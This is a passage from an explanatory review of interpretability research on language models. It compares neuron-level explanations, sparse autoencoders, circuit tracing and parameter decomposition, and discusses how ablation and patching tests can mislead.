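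A low score can mean that a neuron has no single job, or that GPT-4 explained it poorly or had trouble turning a good explanation into predictions. The experiment could not distinguish between these possibilities. Neo and colleagues had a similar problem with GPT-4's explanations of attention heads. Human raters also did poorly. When Anthropic researchers scored neurons in a one-layer model in 2023, the median neuron got 0 out of 14. According to Cammarata, that score meant the rater could not form any hypothesis.

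*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* looked for neurons that reappear when researchers train the same kind of model again from a different random start, on the hypothesis that such neurons are likely to be interpretable. Only 1% to 5% of neurons had a counterpart that consistently activated on the same text in the other models, and these universal neurons usually had a clear interpretation. Some of the others may also be interpretable. For example, if one model has a single neuron for cars and another has separate neurons for taxis and lorries, none of the three will match well across models, although all are easy to describe.

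By 2024 there was good evidence that some neurons have clear jobs and that the methods of the time could not explain most of the others. Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, which were meant to learn separate features for the concepts that superposition mixes together in individual neurons.

### Two hundred neurons for a verb

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) questioned whether this step was necessary. They compared how many units a circuit needs when it is built from neurons and when it is built from sparse autoencoder features. Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, using four sentence patterns such as "The secretaries near the cars have". For each pattern, they selected units using 300 pairs of singular and plural prompts and evaluated them on 40 other pairs.

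They measured the result with the logit difference m between the right and wrong verb forms. To test a circuit, they set the units outside it to their average activations, and then did the reverse:

faithfulness = [m(circuit only) − m(all units averaged)] / [m(full model) − m(all units averaged)]

completeness = [m(circuit averaged) − m(all units averaged)] / [m(full model) − m(all units averaged)]

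Suppose the difference is 4 in the full model and 0 when every unit is set to its average. If the circuit alone gives 3.6, its faithfulness is 0.9. If the model without the circuit gives 0.2, the completeness is 0.05. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. Faithfulness corresponds roughly to sufficiency, and low completeness to necessity.

Earlier comparisons had often used the entries of an MLP layer's output, where the contributions of thousands of neurons are already mixed together. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations of the hidden units themselves, one of two changes that made neurons competitive. This reduced the size of the circuits about a hundredfold. They attribute the reduction to the activation function, which acts on each hidden unit separately and so favors features that align with those units.

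The other change was a better way to choose neurons. For each neuron, they multiplied two numbers:

score = (activation on the original prompt − activation on the changed prompt) × (change in m per unit of activation)

The usual method estimates the second number by averaging over many intermediate activations, which is slow and noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues instead used RelP, which freezes the attention pattern, the rescaling and part of each activation function at their values for a given prompt. The model then behaves like a linear function around that prompt, and one backward pass gives the scores for all the neurons. They used this simplified model only to choose neurons and tested the circuits in the original model.

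With both changes, around 200 of Llama 3.1 8B's roughly 459,000 neurons (fewer than one in 2,000) were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. That is about the same as the number of sparse autoencoder features needed. But the 200 neurons are not the complete mechanism for agreement, because the test leaves the attention heads working normally, and Yao and colleagues had found that a single head was responsible for much of the agreement behavior in Pythia-1B.

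The connections between neurons were far less sparse. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 connections to reach 80% faithfulness. They say a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

A small circuit also doesn't show that its neurons have one job. The test identifies which neurons matter for agreement, and a neuron could pass it while also contributing to arithmetic or Spanish spelling, as long as those activities don't interfere with the verb.

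A second experiment, on questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", comes closer to testing what the neurons do. For this question, the method found 257 neurons in the instruction-tuned version of the model. Arora and colleagues used the neurons' automatically written descriptions to pick out 23 and sort them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They scaled each group's activation up or down. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "state", mostly as the labels suggested. For example, suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name the capitals of other states.

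Neuron 8079 in layer 23 could alone switch the top answer from the capital to the state in a majority of the 50 questions. The researchers scaled its activation only between zero and twice its normal value, so this is better evidence of its normal role than the extreme changes in the entity-cell experiments. But the labels do not always fit exactly. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the three "say Austin" neurons has the description "words ending in 'un'". The researchers chose these 23 neurons for their meaningful descriptions, so they provide little evidence about the other 234, let alone about a typical neuron in the model.

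### The claim that neurons are already clean

Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability start-up Goodfire, makes a much more general claim in his essay, published on 15 October 2026 as a "working hypothesis". From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and about 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters.

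A pole is one end of a neuron's range of activation. A gated neuron can have strongly negative or strongly positive activations, and the texts at the two extremes may have nothing in common, so Cammarata judges each pole separately. Arora and colleagues mark their neurons with a plus or a minus for the same reason. The neuron that affected the capitals is neuron 8079, marked with a minus.

A neuron can therefore have two unrelated jobs and still count as two clean poles. Even if 90% of poles are clean, the share of neurons with both poles clean can be lower. It would be 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% if the two poles were independent, though in practice they may not be. For many purposes it does no harm to treat each pole as a separate unit, but the 90% figure is not the share of neurons that have one job.

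A gated neuron may do more than its two poles show, since the strongest positive activations of Gerstner and Schütze's OLMo neuron did not reveal its link with "again".

Cammarata attributes most of the apparent mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron extends from its first job to related ones, and from those to further ones. One neuron began by detecting "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then came to detect "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call the first and last unrelated. Under superposition, a neuron would instead combine unrelated concepts that rarely occur together.

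The essay's most detailed evidence comes from image models. Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1 with architectural improvements that researchers had since developed for other reasons. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were in an improved version of the same size, trained on the same data. He then varied the size by a factor of 300. Neurons in smaller models covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, which a larger model divided among several neurons. They did not respond to more unrelated things, as they should have if superposition were a response to a shortage of neurons.

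Cammarata also withdraws an example that he and Olah once used to introduce superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They had thought the network was storing the car feature where later neurons could recover it, but Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. This is a strong objection to the example, because stored information has no use if nothing reads it. It removes one piece of evidence for superposition but does not show that superposition is rare in language models.

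### Why 1.7% and 70% are not comparable

According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL have just one main meaning. Much of the attention went to the contrast with 2023, when the OpenAI project interpreted 1.7% of the neurons in the same model.

The two figures are hard to compare because they measure different things. The 2023 figure counts neurons for which GPT-4 wrote an explanation that predicted their activations well, while the 2026 figure counts neurons that seem to have one main meaning. Sample size is not the problem, since for a random sample of 500, the margin of error around 70% is about four percentage points either way.

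A neuron could meet the newer standard and fail the older one. Suppose a neuron is strongly active in text about shipwrecks and weakly active in text about many other journeys. "Shipwrecks" fairly describes its main meaning. But GPT-4 might have described it as "disasters", or described it correctly and then predicted its activity on each word inaccurately. Either mistake would lower the score even if the neuron had only one job.

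Cammarata also used modern AI systems for the new count. Some of the rise from 1.7% to 70% must come from better explanations of the same neurons, and some from a more permissive question. The published figures do not show how much comes from each. Applying the 2023 scoring to today's explanations of the 500 sampled neurons could help separate the two.

The 90% for Qwen3-32B also comes from a newer model than the 1.7%, and it is a share of poles rather than neurons. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, considers the essay a solid contribution but objects that the jump was not like-for-like. He also notes that some of the most enthusiastic reactions came from people outside interpretability, while researchers in the field were more restrained.

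### When do two meanings count as one?

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he thinks its definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

The cat-and-car neuron shows why it is hard to tell whether a neuron has one job. Cammarata now thinks that it detects V shapes, which can appear in both the face of a cat and the front of a car. As the new label predicts, and the old one did not, the neuron also responds to fox faces, V-shaped flames and the corner of a pool table, but not to the face of a dobermann, and round shapes inhibit it. This is good evidence that the original mixture of cats and cars was not arbitrary.

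But according to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata clarified in a revision of 30 October that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common. A researcher who silenced the neuron to find where the model recognises cats would therefore also affect its recognition of cars. A single description can cover everything a neuron does even if the neuron is not specific to any of the things a researcher wants to locate.

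Recursive generalization makes it even easier to group meanings together, because each new meaning a neuron picks up only has to be close to the previous one. Although "iy" and "do it yourself" have a known shared history, a neuron that responds to both is no more useful for locating "iy" than one that responds to an arbitrary mixture.

There is also a risk of finding connections after the fact. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* illustrates Cammarata's view with an invented neuron that responds to sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, among other things, all of which Italy produces. But with enough effort, a person can find something in common among many random lists. To test the explanation, one would check whether "made in Italy" predicts the neuron's response to things that were not on the list, such as Italian and Japanese motorcycles.

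Some of the essay's examples are stronger because anyone can check the connection. In one large language model, Cammarata found a neuron that responded mostly to "pr" but also to encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. The decoded addresses contained words with "pr", and translating the Bengali also revealed a connection to "pr".

Cammarata says that the share of neurons with one job depends on what counts as one thing and on how weak an activation the researcher considers. A Trump neuron also activates weakly for people related to him and for MAGA hats, and a Titanic neuron for other voyages and the steam engines of the period. In the sets he examined more closely, he estimates that closer to 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures, looking only at strong activations, but he calls these samples relatively small. He would have preferred not to give a single score, but included a rough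 one because early readers felt lost without it.

He also points out that a neuron can seem to have more jobs than it does. His tools sometimes made the Titanic neuron seem to have unrelated jobs because they used only the preceding text, when the neuron was often responding to the fact that "boat" was likely to come next. Like the neuron for " an", it made sense only when the next word was taken into account.

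### Can the descriptions predict anything?

Checking what someone can predict from a description is a better test than judging whether it sounds unified. The technical paper Cammarata had promised, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 10 November 2026. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks.

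They first tested how much the model depends on weak activations by removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in each run, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. If the loss started at 2.0, it would rise to about 2.06, and the probability of the correct token would typically be about 6% lower. This supports Cammarata's decision to concentrate on strong activations. But because loss is an average, the model could entirely lose a behaviour that appears in one text in a million, and the loss would barely change.

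Tigges and colleagues judged how many jobs a neuron has by looking at its connections instead of comparing the texts that activate it. For each strong activation, they traced which earlier neurons caused it and which later neurons used it. They then grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more to the model's output than the others. They acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

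This approach is stricter than looking for a common theme, because it would separate two uses of a neuron that a cleverly worded description might combine. It also measures something different in a different model, so it does not directly confirm the 90% figure.

AI agents then wrote descriptions of the neurons, and the researchers tested these in several ways:

- A second model used the description to judge whether a neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
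- The researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair.
- A model used the description to write new text, which activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The first result is less impressive than it sounds, because random text is an easy comparison. One of the paper's examples is a neuron that usually responds to Colorado but occasionally to tornadoes. A judge that knew only about Colorado could easily tell the neuron's usual passages from random ones, but it would miss the tornadoes. It might also be wrong about whether the neuron responds to neighbouring states, and random text would rarely test this.

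The simulation is more convincing because it tests whether the description predicts activation strength from token to token, and it measures success by the effect on the model. However, it covers only strong activations, and about a quarter of the repairable damage remained. Cammarata is also a co-author, and all the researchers work at Goodfire, so this is a more detailed case for his claim but not an independent check.

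Nanda's other objection is that, even with very accurate descriptions, researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. His example, as Hindustan Times reports it, is a neuron for pointed objects that becomes part of a plan to take over the world when a neuron for socks is also active. Researchers couldn't infer this from the descriptions of the two neurons. There are far more combinations of neurons than single neurons, too many for researchers to describe each combination.

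Cammarata argues that a network's size also helps. Neurons in larger models have narrower roles and are easier to recognise, and each explanation limits what the neighbouring neurons could be doing, so the work should become easier as researchers explain more neurons. This may be true of the combinations that a model uses regularly, but it is less certain for rare ones, which may not appear in the texts that researchers used to study the model.

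testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, congratulates the Goodfire researchers but recalls that one reason for studying the insides of models was to anticipate problems before anyone sees them in use. For that purpose, a description has to hold in unfamiliar situations, and a test on ordinary text is weak evidence that it will.

### What neurons write

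Most judgements that a neuron is polysemantic are based on the texts that activate it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, instead looked at what neurons contribute to the output. They did this work in Anthropic's fellowship programme, independently of Goodfire.

A neuron that responds to many things can still have a simple output, because it always adds or subtracts the same vector. Shone and Dunlap give the example of neuron 2760 in layer 28 of the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. It adds "John" in response to a question about a password-cracking tool, John the Ripper, and to a question about who wrote the fourth Gospel. From the prompts alone, these would look like unrelated jobs. An automatic description of what activates the neuron does not mention "John".

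In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This agrees with Cammarata's view that arbitrary mixtures are rare, but their measure differs from his. Theirs depends only on what the neuron adds, whereas his would still require the "John" neuron's inputs to have something in common.

The example also shows that a neuron's clean output may be of little help in locating a fact. Silencing the "John" neuron could weaken both the answer about the Gospel and the answer about the password tool, so the neuron is not specific to either fact. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, which generally represent concepts related to the fact. They therefore see facts as spread across many neurons but still readable.

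*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a companion piece by the same researchers, used neurons to detect harmful text. It selected them by what activates them and what they write, without training a classifier. These neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The gap suggests that some of the information about harm lies outside the neurons whose descriptions mention it, or in combinations that no single description captures. It does not prove that the neurons have several jobs, because a trained classifier can combine weak evidence from many places and adapt to the labels in the test.

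## Do learned features locate concepts better than neurons?

If many neurons each contribute a little to a "plural" direction, a search through single neurons will find only fragments of it. Sparse autoencoders instead learn directions from the model's activity, without being given a list of concepts. Researchers then work out what each direction represents from the texts that activate it.

### Rebuilding activity from a few features

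A sparse autoencoder is a network with a single wide hidden layer, and each hidden unit is a feature. Given an activity vector x, the encoder computes an activation f for every feature. The decoder then adds up the features' directions to rebuild x:

f_i = ReLU(w_i · (x − b) + c_i)

x̂ = b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + …

Here w_i is the pattern that feature i detects, d_i is its direction, which has length 1, and b and c_i are learned constants. The ReLU keeps a feature silent unless its pattern is present. Training minimises

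L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (f_1 + f_2 + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes feature activation, which pushes the autoencoder to use few features at a time, and λ sets the balance between the two. Suppose λ is 0.3 and x contains 0.1 of some direction. Including that direction would reduce the error by 0.1² = 0.01 but add a penalty of 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, so the autoencoder leaves it out. If x contained 1.0 of the direction, including it would reduce the error by 1 and add a penalty of only 0.3, so the feature would become active. A newer design, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k most active features.

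This loss does not depend on what the model does with x. Like a probe, a feature can therefore pick up information that the model ignores, so researchers still have to intervene on the feature to show that the model uses it.

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied the method to a one-layer model with 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion samples of the neurons' activity, and studied one set of 4,096 features in detail. They chose autoencoders partly because a more powerful method might recover features that the model cannot access. An autoencoder is similar in form to an MLP layer, so the model could plausibly extract any feature that the autoencoder can.

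In 2024, Anthropic scaled sparse autoencoders up to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and learned as many as 34 million features. When the researchers strongly amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model mentioned the bridge in response to almost any prompt. This shows that the feature can make the model talk about the bridge, but the model's knowledge of the bridge could still depend on other features.

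### From Dallas to Austin

A list of features does not show how a model gets from a question to an answer. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore built a replacement model that uses learned features in place of MLP neurons. The features come from a cross-layer transcoder. Like the transcoders in Hanna and Ameisen's experiments, this transcoder learns to reproduce MLP outputs, but each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

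The copy is imperfect. For an 18-layer test model, the largest version had 10 million features and agreed with the original about the most likely next token on 50% of prompts. (This was a fairly hard test, limited to tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence.) To study a particular prompt, the researchers add error terms that make up the difference between the two models. They also freeze the attention patterns and rescaling factors at the original model's values. The output then matches exactly, and the input to each feature becomes a simple sum of contributions from earlier ones:

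contribution of s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t

In an invented example, a "Texas" feature with an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 2 to a "say Austin" feature. A "say a capital" feature with an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.4 contributes 1.2. An error term adds 0.3, so the total is 3.5, and the researcher can see where each part came from. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows between features. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so researchers prune the graph to the most influential ones and group related features by hand.

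Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, using 30 million features. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate "say a capital" features. "Texas" and "say a capital" then jointly promote "say Austin". Another path leads from "Dallas" to "say Austin" without passing through "Texas".

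The researchers tested this account in the original model. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "say a capital" led to answers that were not capitals. For the most direct test, they found the features for California by running the same analysis on a prompt about Oakland. When they activated these features in the Dallas prompt and inhibited "Texas", the model answered "Sacramento".

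This is good evidence that the model uses a representation of the state on the way to its answer, because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not produce the capital of California. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before they measured the effects. But to inhibit a feature, they set it to a negative multiple of its normal value, which is a larger change than removing it. Their procedure also holds the early layers at values that guarantee the predicted direct effects there, so part of the agreement between graph and experiment is automatic. They consider the change in the model's answer the most important evidence.

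Other graphs fit findings from earlier methods. For "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", Ameisen and colleagues found that one path from "sport" promotes many sports and another from the name promotes basketball. Inhibiting either group of features affected the answer a lot but the other group much less. Chughtai and colleagues had found partial answers adding up in much the same way in attention heads.

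The method can also show at which token a function occurs. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a couplet ending in "rabbit", features for that word were active at the line break, before the second line began. Replacing them with features for "green" changed the ending only if the researchers did so at the line break. They found such planned words in about half of the poems they examined. Hanna and Ameisen had found little evidence that the Qwen-3 models used an upcoming rhyme to shape a line, so this kind of planning may be limited to more capable models.

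### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, and even in those the graphs capture only a small part of the mechanism.

Attention causes many of the failures, because the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. For a multiple-choice question, the method therefore misses the step where the model uses the fact. When asked to choose the year the Second World War ended, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly picks option B, 1945. The graph traces this answer to a feature that marks the correct option, but it does not explain how the model recognised 1945 as correct.

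The error terms are another gap, because they have no inputs and no interpretation. When a request for malware was disguised with odd capital letters, the graph showed almost nothing but error at the disguised words, so the researchers could not trace the model's refusal back to those words. The average reconstruction error was about 11.5% in the 18-layer model and 21.7% in Haiku. The same disturbance had reasonably similar effects on the replacement and original models one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

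A cross-layer feature is also hard to treat as a location because it may write to many layers at once, while the original model may have reached the same result in several steps. On a prompt about Copenhagen, single-layer transcoders showed a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version collapsed into features in the first layer. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports a similar effect in a toy model with a known mechanism, where the transcoder rewrote a multi-step circuit as a sum of one-step circuits. The penalty on active features can encourage this.

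For the Dallas prompt, this bias probably makes the two-step path more credible, since the method would tend to hide such a path rather than invent one. The shortcut from Dallas to Austin is more doubtful, because it may be a two-step process in Claude that the transcoder has flattened into one step.

Ameisen and colleagues found that their features scored better than neurons on all their measures of interpretability and graph quality, but their baseline kept every neuron above a fixed activation level. Arora and colleagues instead chose neurons by their effect on the answer, and their circuits for subject-verb agreement needed about as many neurons as autoencoder features. Features may be easier to label, but circuits built from them are not always smaller.

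According to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode have since replicated and extended circuit tracing.

### Different seeds, different features

If features are real parts of a model, two autoencoders trained on the same activity should find the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on the same MLP layer of Pythia-160M. Both had about 32,000 features and saw the same data in the same order, but they started from different random seeds, which set their initial weights.

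Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm to pair each feature in the first autoencoder with one in the second, maximizing the total similarity across pairs. They did this once for the encoder patterns and once for the decoder directions, and counted a feature as shared if it got the same counterpart both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. This standard is fairly lenient, since it allows an angle of about 45 degrees, yet only 42% of the features were shared. In Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, 30% were shared. With nine seeds for the Pythia layer, about 35% of an autoencoder's features still appeared in none of the others.

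The features that appeared only once were harder to interpret on average, but many had clear descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A researcher who found it could reasonably think they had located that concept, but a second training run might not produce the same feature.

The result depends partly on the type of autoencoder. Autoencoders with ReLU and an activation penalty were more consistent than TopK versions. Earlier studies of GPT-2 with smaller ReLU autoencoders had found more than 90% of features shared. But a more consistent method is not necessarily more accurate, since it could produce the same error every time.

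Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer the most detailed defence. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature in one autoencoder, they calculated how many of the other 95 contained a similar direction:

reappearance rate = number of other autoencoders with a match / 95

The average rate was about 0.75. Most features had rates near 0 or 1, so the researchers compared stable features (0.95 or higher) with unstable ones (0.05 or lower). Unstable features were active less than half as often, and their descriptions more often concerned spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of these descriptions, compared with 11.3% for stable features. Removing unstable features did little damage to the reconstruction or to the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times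 as many unstable features as stable ones.

The direction of each unstable feature was unreliable across seeds, but together these features covered much the same region of the activity space every time. That region may therefore be a reproducible location. However, it spanned roughly 60% of the available dimensions by the researchers' measure, which is too broad to locate any one concept precisely. A feature that matters little on average could also matter a great deal for a rare fact.

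### "Einstein" and the missing word "short"

Researchers also have to choose how many features to learn. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared eight autoencoders, with 768 to 98,304 features, for one layer of GPT-2 Small. They moved features from larger autoencoders into smaller ones. Some improved the smaller autoencoder's reconstruction because they captured information it had missed. Others mostly duplicated existing features and worked only as replacements for them.

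Larger autoencoders often split a feature into more specific ones. In Bricken and colleagues' model, a feature for base64-encoded text split into three, one of which was for digits. Larger autoencoders also combine features. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. Six features can describe every coloured shape, with two active for each. Nine features, such as "blue square", can do this with only one active. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the nine, although the model may represent colour and shape separately.

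To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the first. It split an "Einstein" feature into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". So the location of Einstein's link with Germany depends on the autoencoder. One might have a single feature for Einstein, while another might represent him with several features that also apply to other people. Leask and colleagues still consider autoencoders useful and recommend trying several sizes for each task.

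Circuit tracing has the same problem. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but found none. The researchers can group related features by hand, but then they have partly constructed the unit they locate.

Splitting does little harm if the parts are easy to recognise. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes absorption, which is harder to notice. A general feature seems to cover a whole concept but does not activate on some examples, because more specific features have taken over its role there.

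The penalty explains why. Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" are two directions at right angles, each of length 1, and that the word "short" contains both. With one feature for each direction, both have an activation of 1, for a total of 2. If the autoencoder instead tilts the "short" feature halfway between the two directions, that feature alone reconstructs the activity perfectly with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. The loss is then lower, as long as the "starts with S" feature learns not to activate on "short".

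Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data made from four known features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only together with another.

They then found it in Gemma-2-2B. In one autoencoder, feature 6510 detected words beginning with S quite well but did not activate on "short", where feature 1085 was active instead. Feature 1085 contained about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction but was about five times as active, so it supplied roughly the same amount. Removing it had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. After the researchers took the "starts with S" part out of feature 1085, removing the rest had no significant effect.

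Absorption appeared in all of the hundreds of autoencoders tested, and changing their size or the penalty did not eliminate it. Switching off feature 6510 to remove the model's knowledge of which words start with S would leave its knowledge about "short" intact. Unlike a neuron with several functions, which responds to too many inputs, a feature with absorption responds to too few, and the texts that activate it most strongly don't reveal that it misses any.

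Ameisen and colleagues think the remedy will need features at several levels of generality. *Tree SAE* (2026) tries this with a hierarchy of features and checks for absorption with Chanin and colleagues' first-letter test.

### Features in an untrained model

A model with random weights has learned no facts or grammar, so it should lack features that locate learned functions. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of them with random weights. A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder, then used each description to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage were those where the feature was active.

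In many settings, random models had similar scores to trained ones, especially among the larger models. Scores were close to chance only in a control where the same token received a different random vector each time. This suggests that random models can match trained ones because even a random network usually represents "lion" similarly in different sentences. An autoencoder can therefore find a "lion" feature that is easy to describe, although the network has learned nothing about lions.

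Features in trained models became less tied to single tokens in later layers, whereas those in random models stayed specific to one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues accept that some features reflect what a model has learned, and they cite a study of chess models in which autoencoders did much better on trained networks. Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear difference between trained and random versions of a one-layer model. A good description score is weak evidence that a feature locates a concept, but a feature that responds to one idea expressed in many different words is harder to explain without learning.

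### Against simpler methods

Researchers can often find a concept without an autoencoder. AxBench, a benchmark that Stanford researchers published in January 2025, compared ways to detect a given concept in a model's activity and to steer the model towards it. Autoencoders were not competitive on either task. A better way to detect a concept was to subtract the model's average activity on texts without the concept from its average on texts with it. Asking for the concept in the prompt steered the model better than any method tested that changed its activity.

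Google DeepMind reported similarly disappointing results in March 2025, when its researchers tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests. Linear probes on the model's raw activity worked almost perfectly, even on unfamiliar kinds of data, while probes limited to a few autoencoder features generalised worse. The team then made autoencoders a lower priority, though it did not regard them as useless. Shone and Dunlap's neurons for harmful text, chosen from descriptions, also performed worse than trained classifiers, so neither features nor neurons have an obvious advantage for detecting harmful content.

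A later reply to AxBench argues that autoencoders can outperform simple baselines at steering. Defenders of autoencoders can also object that these tests start with concepts people have already named and labelled. Autoencoders need no labels, so researchers may be able to use them to find concepts that nobody thought to look for. This is an advantage for exploration, but it doesn't make the features better at locating concepts. Once researchers have found a concept this way, a probe trained for it may find a more accurate direction.

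### Fewer connections from the start

Another option is to train a model that is easier to interpret. Bricken and colleagues tried this before 2023 by letting only a few neurons be active at once, and concluded that the approach couldn't work. Their argument uses a single neuron and four equally common situations, A to D, each followed by a different token.

If the neuron is active only in A, the model predicts A's token with certainty but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time:

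loss = ¼ · 0 + ¾ · ln 3 ≈ 0.82

If the neuron is active in both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens:

loss = ln 2 ≈ 0.69

The neuron with two unrelated jobs gives better predictions, so training favours it, although nothing here is in superposition.

In November 2025, OpenAI researchers reported a different restriction: they trained small transformers on Python code with almost all of the weights forced to zero, so that each neuron could connect to only a few others. This makes it harder for one neuron to serve several unrelated functions, because each function tends to need its own connections. The circuits for a set of simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar losses.

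One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double ones, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the text. This circuit is small enough to read in full. It can do the task without the rest of the model, and removing its few connections makes the model fail.

OpenAI estimated that these sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and found it difficult to keep circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. A clear circuit in a specially trained model also does not show that an ordinary model does the task in the same way, and OpenAI's attempts to link a sparse model to an existing ordinary one were preliminary.

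### Splitting up the weights

Autoencoders and transcoders describe activity, but a stored fact has to be in the weights. Parameter decomposition looks for it there. Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues introduced one version in early 2025, which writes a network's weights W as a sum of components:

W = P_1 + P_2 + … + P_n

The components must add up to the original weights. Each should be simple, and any one input should need as few of them as possible. If a network had learned separate mechanisms for recalling the capitals of France and Japan, one component might be enough to produce "Paris" and another to produce "Tokyo", even if both used the same neurons. Removing the first component should then affect only the network's recall of France's capital.

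This comes closer than a dictionary of features to showing where a model stores something, because the components are parts of the model itself. But the components are hard to find. Each can be as large as the whole network, and the first method's results depended heavily on its settings. A second version, later in 2025, used much smaller components and learned which ones were unnecessary for a given input. Both studies used small networks, and the researchers mostly knew in advance what mechanisms to expect. The experiments show that the approach can recover a known mechanism, which is much easier than finding an unknown one in a language model.

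## Why can tests of location mislead or disagree?

Researchers mostly rely on ablation and activation patching, whether they study neurons, attention heads or learned features. These tests can point to the wrong place even when researchers choose a sensible unit to study and measure it exactly.

Heimersheim and Nanda's logic gates showed how this can happen, and a numerical example illustrates a further problem. Suppose that components A and B each add 3 to a score, and the model answers correctly if the score is at least 2. Removing either component leaves a score of 3, so the model still answers correctly. Testing one component at a time therefore suggests that neither matters, but removing both leaves 0 and the model answers incorrectly. If the model instead needs a score of at least 5, removing either component makes it answer incorrectly, but copying only one into a run that lacks both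 does not restore the correct answer.

When the model needs a score of only 2, the researcher could avoid the mistake by measuring the score itself, which halves when A is removed. But this fails if B compensates, for example by adding 6 whenever A is missing. The score is then 6 with or without A, although A supplies half of it in every normal run.

### Who got the drink?

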